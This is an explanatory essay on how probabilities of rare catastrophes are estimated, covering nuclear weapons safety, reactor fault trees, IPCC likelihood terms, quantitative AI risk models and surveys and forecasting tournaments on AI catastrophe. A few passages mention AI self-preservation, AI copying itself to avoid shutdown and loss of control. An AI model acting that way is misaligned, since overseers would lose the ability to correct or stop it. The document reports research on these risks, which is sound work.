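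Twelve years without a detonation are only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 22% a year, there would still have been a 5% chance of no detonation in those 12 years. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/14, or 7%, for a detonation in the thirteenth year, and Jeffreys's prior gives about 4%. These estimates are poor because they ignore everything engineers knew about the weapons, but they show how little could be concluded from the record alone.

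The record was also less reassuring if the military planned to handle weapons more often. If crews had moved weapons 10,000 times a year for 12 years without a detonation, then with a uniform prior on the risk per move, the probability of at least one detonation would be 8% in the next 10,000 moves and 45% in the next 100,000.

That October, Fred Iklé completed a memorandum on the risk with help from the statistician Albert Madansky and the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson. Iklé was a social scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, describes the memorandum as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that stop a warhead from firing unless they detect the conditions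 of an authorised attack.

People can agree on such measures without agreeing on a probability. If locks for every weapon cost a ten-thousandth as much as the damage from one detonation, they are worth buying as long as they lower the probability of a detonation by more than 1 in 10,000. Someone who thought the risk was 1% and someone who thought it was 5% could both easily believe that the locks would lower it by that much.

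Sharon Bertsch McGrayne's popular history of Bayes' theorem, *The Theory That Would Not Die* (2011), made the RAND study well known as a Bayesian success. Retellings have since garbled it. At least one credits Savage instead of Madansky and illustrates the reasoning with made-up numbers: a 0.1% yearly probability of a detonation, a 5% yearly probability of a serious weapons accident, and the assumption that every detonation starts with such an accident. Bayes' theorem then gives

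0.001 × 1/0.05 = 2%

The 2% is the probability of a detonation *given that an accident has happened*. The yearly risk is 5% of 2%, which is the same 0.1% as before. The retelling wrongly presents the 2% as the corrected yearly risk, which would be 20 times what the Air Force had assumed.

The credit for the locks is also less clear than the story suggests. An obituary of Madansky on the website of the synagogue Tifereth Israel says his report recommended coded locks and approval by at least two people before a launch. But RAND's 1959 *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* also suggested locks that would open only with a coded combination from military commanders, so the idea was circulating at RAND.

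Other officials asked how much risk would be acceptable. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, explains the answer of one study from Sandia, a weapons laboratory: an accidental detonation should cost no more American lives per year, on average, than natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. If those disasters killed 500 people a year and a bomb would kill 500,000, that would allow one detonation every 1,000 years. (Hellman does not endorse this assumption.)

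In 1968 Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, set much stricter limits. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports numerous accidents and close calls but no accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation. Even an 80-year record without one only makes yearly risks above about 4% implausible. Engineers also could not crash a million bombers to check the accident limit directly, so they had to calculate the probability from the weapon's parts.

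### Building a probability from parts

One way to do this is with a *fault tree*. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the method's use at Sandia to the mid-1960s. An engineer starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If several things must all go wrong, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If any one is enough, the engineer adds them, with a small correction for cases where two happen together.

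For example, a reactor might need electricity to cool its core. The outside supply has a 10% chance of failing in any year. The plant has two backup generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start, and both connect through one switch, which fails 0.01% of the time.

1. Both generators fail: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
2. Both generators fail, or the switch does: 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.0005.
3. This happens when the outside supply is down: 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005 per year, or once in 20,000 years.

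Grids, generators and switches fail often enough that their failure rates can be estimated without waiting 20,000 years for an accident. A frequentist can accept all three inputs. But step 1 assumes that the generators fail independently. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood in the room they share, the probability that both fail rises to about 0.0023, and the accident becomes a once-in-4,100-years event. This is roughly what happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators. Weapons designers also worried about shared causes. The National Security Archive describes a recurring concern in the 1960s and 1970s that one weapon's accidental detonation could set off others nearby.

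An *event tree* works in the other direction, starting with a failure and tracing it through each safety system that might stop it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 the first large-scale use of both methods. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the team, which estimated that the core of a reactor like the two it had studied would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

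The study drew heavy criticism. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of its general method but found that it had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. A fault tree gives zero probability to any cause that the engineers left out, and the stated range usually covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the tree. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary. Two months later, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

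That accident didn't refute the estimate. US power reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by now was 22%. The world total is over 20,000 reactor-years, with core melts at three sites (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). At the same rate, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The estimate therefore looks somewhat optimistic for the world's reactors, but the study covered American designs and Chernobyl's was very different, so the choice of which reactors to count raises the reference class problem again.

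Engineers also disagreed about what these numbers meant. In a 1990 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis defended the Bayesian view that they are degrees of belief, because safety assessments have to combine statistics with expert opinion. He distinguished a model of the physical world, which may include randomness, from people's uncertainty about the model and its parameters. An engineer might think that accidents happen at random, at a rate of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and consider the two rates equally likely. The probability of an accident in the next reactor-year is then the average, about 1 in 1,800. After 1,000 reactor-years without an accident, the lower rate has a probability of 71%, and the average falls to about 1 in 2,800.

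This justifies asking experts for numbers, but doesn't ensure that the numbers are good. Regulators therefore developed *structured expert elicitation*, in which experts answer precise questions under fixed rules. In the *Delphi method*, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts first give separate estimates with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts then revise their estimates over further rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and that a later assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and took years.

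### Two scales for climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports probability and quality of evidence separately. Its likelihood scale uses words with fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
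| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The IPCC tells its authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. Confidence is close to what Keynes meant by weight. For instance, in its 2021 report the IPCC judged it very likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by between 2°C and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit and only medium confidence in the upper one.

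Because the IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, its reports can also describe a possible outcome without giving its probability. The 2021 report projected that, with very high emissions, the sea would likely rise by 0.6 to 1.0 metres by 2100. It gave no probability for a rise approaching 2 metres, but said this could not be ruled out because scientists understand the ice sheets too poorly. Someone designing a sea wall still has to decide how high to build it. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues had surveyed a panel of ice-sheet experts, and the resulting 90% range for high emissions extended above 2 metres, which implies at least a 5% probability of a rise that large.

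Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's likelihood terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports, first in the United States and later in 24 countries. People typically took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, interpreting "very likely" as less than 90% and "very unlikely" as more than 10%. Printing the numerical range next to the words helped, although many people still gave answers outside it.

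### Splitting an AI risk into steps

AI developers mostly measure what their models can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that these measurements are only an input to a risk estimate. A model that is good at writing malicious software does little damage if few criminals use it or their targets are well defended.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to fill in the missing steps. They choose a scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and estimate how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They make these estimates first for attackers who use little or no AI, then for attackers with a model of a given ability.

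In an example with invented numbers, 20 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year. The three stages of an attack have success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%, so 4% of attempts succeed. The eight successful attacks a year cost $5 million each, or $40 million in total. If AI lets each group make 15 attempts a year and doubles the chance of success at the hardest stage, 24 attacks succeed and the total cost triples to $120 million.

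Few of these quantities have good records, so experts estimate them. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws a value for each quantity from the experts' distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

Like the two generators, the stages may not be independent. Suppose each of three stages is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% chance of success. If the three chances are unrelated, an attack succeeds 2.7% of the time on average. If they are either all 10% or all 50%, perhaps because the stages depend on the same skill, the average is 6.3%. Touzet and colleagues think published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such links. *Bayesian networks* can represent them by giving each event a probability that depends on the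 events leading to it, but someone has to estimate the extra probabilities.

Murray and colleagues use what they call key risk indicators to update their estimates with new test results. In an earlier study, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from a language model. The experts assumed a 25% chance without the model, and considered five versions of it, each just able to solve a harder problem from a standard test. When a new model comes out, its test score determines which of the experts' estimates applies. This is quick, but the score is evidence only about what the model can do. It doesn't test the experts' judgement of how much such a model would help an attacker. If they misjudged this, every later update will contain the same error.

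### Asking language models instead of experts

Few people know enough about both AI and a specific threat such as ransomware, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators. Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi procedure with language models, with copies of a model playing different experts and another playing the facilitator. Nobody knows the true values of the risks they want to estimate, so they first tested whether these panels could predict something checkable. They hid an AI system's score on a cybersecurity test and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from other systems' scores.

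On three tests, estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other systems' scores. Most of the accuracy came from identifying the systems. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the tests, the correlation fell below zero on two of the tests.

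The simulated experts' ranges were much too narrow, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. On one test, the estimates were furthest off for a system that did better than every system the panel had seen. That is worrying for forecasting the effects of AI systems more capable than any so far.

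They also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cyberattacks and Bamber's on ice sheets. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions and differed most on distant forecasts and open-ended counts, where all the panels were least certain. A persistent gap in a ransomware study came from an ambiguous question. The researchers could reword it and run the simulated panel again, which would be slow and expensive with people. Agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because language models learn from what experts write and may share their mistakes.

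### What the models cover

Estimates can rarely be tested against real harms so far, because, as Murray and colleagues note, there are hardly any data on damage that can be traced directly to AI. The lack of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. Murray and colleagues also argue that a bad model is easier to catch when it gives numbers. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks and the yearly totals don't change, people can find out why.

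Jackson and colleagues drew on a 2026 workshop with 22 experts to list open questions, including which scenarios to model and in how much detail, how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to tell whether a model is good, and who should build and check it. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but they found no consensus on what that is. They think the biggest difference from nuclear power is that reactor engineers can largely list the ways a plant might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in too many settings for such a list. The Lewis group's complaint about understated uncertainty therefore applies even more to AI.

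Touzet and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, like those in aviation and finance, use both probabilities and fixed requirements that a design must meet whatever its estimated risk. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but nobody can yet give firm guarantees about a system whose inner workings are so poorly understood.

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks, where they measure harm in dollars. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to the job market. Jackson and colleagues similarly leave out job losses and biased algorithms.

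Loss of control fits the method least well. Investigators can at least partly count criminal groups and how often they attack, and they have a baseline from attacks that happened before AI. Loss of control of AI has no such baseline. Experts would have to rely on judgement to identify the steps and to estimate nearly all of them.

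## Where do the probabilities given for AI catastrophe come from?

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are overall estimates that people gave when a researcher or journalist asked for one. Few come from a model that splits the risk into steps. People often call this probability "P(doom)", although "doom" can mean anything from human extinction to a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

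Some of the best-known figures are personal estimates stated without a method. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates from two computer scientists, 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and practically zero from Yann LeCun. Other figures come from surveys, which ask many people the same question.

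### Asking AI researchers

The largest survey is by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they contacted researchers who had recently published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Some of these got one of three questions about extinction:

| What is the probability of this? | Answers | Median | Mean |
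|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first outcome, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer when all of them are ranked. The means are much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

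Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet its median and mean estimates were higher. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question, but the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the mention of control made people think of a specific disaster.

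The first two questions also have no deadline, so no number of years without a catastrophe could show that an answer was too high. People who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. If they were also more likely to take part, the survey overstates how worried AI researchers are in general.

### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked other questions. They asked some researchers in which year machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others how likely this was by each of several given years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34.

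The most extreme case they cite comes from a separate study of US college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the risk of extinction from AI at about 5%. Another version of the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples, and the median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so the way the question is asked may affect them less, but nobody has shown how much less.

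The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an audience's answers at Harvard to an adapted version of the first question in the table. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers. Several things could explain the gap, and the comparison can't separate them: the audience had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, their question had an added remark about AI advancing "unimpeded", and AI had improved a lot since 2023.

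### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Philip Tetlock, tried to get more careful answers. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The medians were 12% and 2.13% for a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of people within five years.

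Accuracy on such questions is hard to reward because ordinary scoring rules need an outcome, and forecasters can't be paid in 2100 or after an extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock 2022) discusses *reciprocal scoring*, which instead rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The tournament used it for long-range questions and also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. These incentives give people a reason to take care, but if the whole group makes the same mistake, reciprocal scoring gives the best score to whoever best predicts that mistake.

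Besides expertise, the two groups differed in their ties to the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had been to one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, so some participants may have kept their own estimates close to that number.

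The participants worked alone at first and then argued in teams. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so participants could give AI only part of their attention. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to discuss AI alone. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the 11 "concerned" participants, all of whom were experts. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The researchers chose the two groups because they disagreed with each other, so the groups' medians don't represent any wider population.

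The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to politicians and the public starting to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

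The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many large mammals. The groups were much closer on the probability, over the next thousand years, of a wider set of bad outcomes that included a halving of the population and widespread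 misery. The concerned group's median was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would be more worried if an evaluator found this, while the concerned group would be reassured if none did. But the researchers calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow a typical disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

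Field's survey suggests a simpler reason why AI experts in general disagree, which is that many don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies. The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and that we could always turn it off. Others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. About 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas.

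This doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worried, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about them. The sceptics in the 2023 project understood the arguments and still disagreed, so ignorance of the arguments can't fully explain the disagreement.

### Whose forecasts have done better so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, as these probabilities for what actually happened show:

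| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters', by a factor of about 65 if the outcomes were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the evidence in the experts' favour is weaker than that figure implies.

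The experts did worse on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, hoping to learn whose long-range estimates to trust. The correlation was close to zero, so the results so far don't support either estimate, 3% or 0.38%, over the other.

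### The expert panel in 2026

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry.

The panel's most recent figures on catastrophe come from a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). (The next survey, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits.) The May–June survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The 2022 tournament used nearly the same definition, so it is possible to set the medians side by side:

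| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 12% figure comes from about 30 AI specialists and the 5% figure from a much larger and more varied panel, so the fall doesn't show that experts have become less worried. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both the experts and the superforecasters on that panel predicted a larger impact on society from AI by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters' predictions rose more.

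In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Combining the two figures requires a probability of rapid progress, and the panel's best-known number for that was misreported at first. In late 2025 the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

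Those are different questions. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Their answer should be

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

which is more than twice their probability of rapid progress. The institute had chosen the question because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score the predictions. After readers pointed out the mistake, it corrected the report, but some panel members had probably misread the question too. The error didn't affect the figures for catastrophe.

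The probability depends even more on the threshold for a disaster than on the speed of progress. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage, compared with 2% for a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold between these two. It reports a three-round Delphi study, conducted in late 2025, that asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The highest probability was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions. This figure isn't comparable to the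 tournament's 3% for extinction, because it is an average rather than a median and because a financial loss alone could meet the definition. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added up.

### Asking AI models

Since September 2026 the institute has also published forecasts by AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the median forecast of four leading models at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The 2100 figure is more than double the expert panel's. Forecasts also varied between models, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The institute says it uses AI models because one matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026.

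Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first of Grace and colleagues' extinction questions, five times each. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the AI researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher probabilities.

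The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks they were probably repeating an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained them.

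## Are those probabilities meaningful, and can policy rest on them?

Critics of these probabilities make three claims that are easy to confuse: that the numbers are meaningless, that they are meaningful but too unreliable to use, and that they cannot justify a government in restricting people's freedom. The third could be true even of a fairly good estimate.

Hardly anyone argues outright that the numbers are meaningless. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people give about AI risk, found two speakers who did. They thought a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, and von Mises would have agreed. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* comes close to this view. It accepts that such a number expresses someone's confidence, but denies that it gives anyone else information about the world.

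Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the other two claims in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They largely accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't object to academics or companies forecasting AI risk. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends Bayesian reasoning in general but argues that it can't give a single probability in this case. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) would keep asking experts for probabilities but also wants them to report how much they don't know.

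### The argument from justification

Narayanan and Kapoor think people should ask for the evidence behind a probability of AI catastrophe, just as they would if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. A forecaster might convince a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, a theory, or a good forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for AI catastrophe.

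Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which earlier drivers it uses, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, though Tetlock has suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

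A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are how technology will progress and how governments will respond. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming it needs as much as a brain, but such an estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.

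As for records, someone who is good at predicting elections has not thereby shown any skill at predicting alien landings.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate political argument that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. The ban would hurt people who benefit from such models, and officials would owe them a better explanation than an expert's hunch.

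### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster could exaggerate small risks indefinitely without this showing in their track record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F reports those probabilities exactly. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events.

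1. G's forecasts are wrong for only one event in 100, those with a true probability below the floor of ε = 0.01.
2. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score, or 0.000025. Under the Brier score it is ε³/3, or 0.0000003.
3. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for the logarithmic score and 0.2 for the Brier score.
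4. Luck in an average of N scores shrinks only as 1/√N. N therefore has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

These are rough orders of magnitude. With the constants included, F needs about 2 billion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about 2 trillion to have the same chance of getting the better Brier score.

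The result depends heavily on the two forecasters predicting different events. If they predict the same events, their scores are identical for 99 events in 100, and most of the luck cancels out. About 140,000 forecasts are then enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,400 if every event has a true probability below 1%. Bigger exaggerations are even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, and none happens. That outcome is 20 times as probable under the true probabilities as under the forecasts.

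This kind of exaggeration can be detected with a few hundred or a few thousand comparable questions about rare events, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call it "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody has such a set for AI catastrophe, and a record made up mostly of ordinary questions is a poor substitute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is modestly good at the other questions gets 0.1, which is better.

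Other scores don't remove the difficulty. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from a forecast that is wrong about its extremes, and proposes separate checks for those. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that when two forecasters give ranges that should rarely be wrong, nearly all the information comes from the few outcomes that fall outside one of them. Ten thousand forecasts with 99% ranges provide little more than a hundred useful observations.

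Coelho's results also complicate the suspicion that judging forecasters by their track records fails to screen out exaggeration. When extreme outcomes are scarce, the test that researchers normally use tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which one is better. For example, if 50 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 60% probability that none will happen. If none does, someone who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance will score better than someone who correctly said 1%. A short record without disasters therefore favours whoever gave them the lowest probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute saw something similar in its 2022 tournament, where always predicting no change scored well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't occur.

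Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up in another way. Under this score, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% should report the average, 3.4%, although the middle value is only 0.1%. A Bayesian would say that 3.4% is this person's probability, for the same reason that the engineer who was unsure between two accident rates had to average them. The average depends heavily on the highest value the person takes seriously, but that doesn't make it biased.

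### Does unreliability favour low estimates?

Several critics make the good reply that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That claim compares the probability of extinction with and without restrictions, even though they consider extinction unpredictable. They also want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The critics ask why policies shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high.

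Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by placing the burden of justifying estimates on people who want to restrict freedom. They therefore think it fair to discuss only the reasons why estimates might be too high. This political principle isn't evidence that the risk is low, and other principles are possible. Drug regulators, for instance, put the burden on the company that wants to sell. People who might die in an AI catastrophe could ask developers for a justification too.

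Forecasters defend numbers on the more practical ground that the alternative is usually a vague word. When two officials call a risk "negligible", one may mean one in a hundred and the other one in a million. Numbers also reveal inconsistencies that are harder to notice in words. Suppose a sceptic puts AI catastrophe at one in a million, thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the national grid, and says that such an attack would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times the sceptic's overall estimate.

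But a single overall number is a bad guide to policy for a reason that has nothing to do with its accuracy. It already includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 20% if governments take no precautions and 2% if they do, and thinks there is a 90% chance that they will. The overall probability is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% with precautions and 20% without them, and a forecaster thinks precautions are 90% likely to be taken. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 3.8%. A minister who considers that tolerable and drops the precautions raises the risk to 20%. The useful figure for the minister's decision is the 18-point difference between the risks with and without precautions, which most surveys don't collect.

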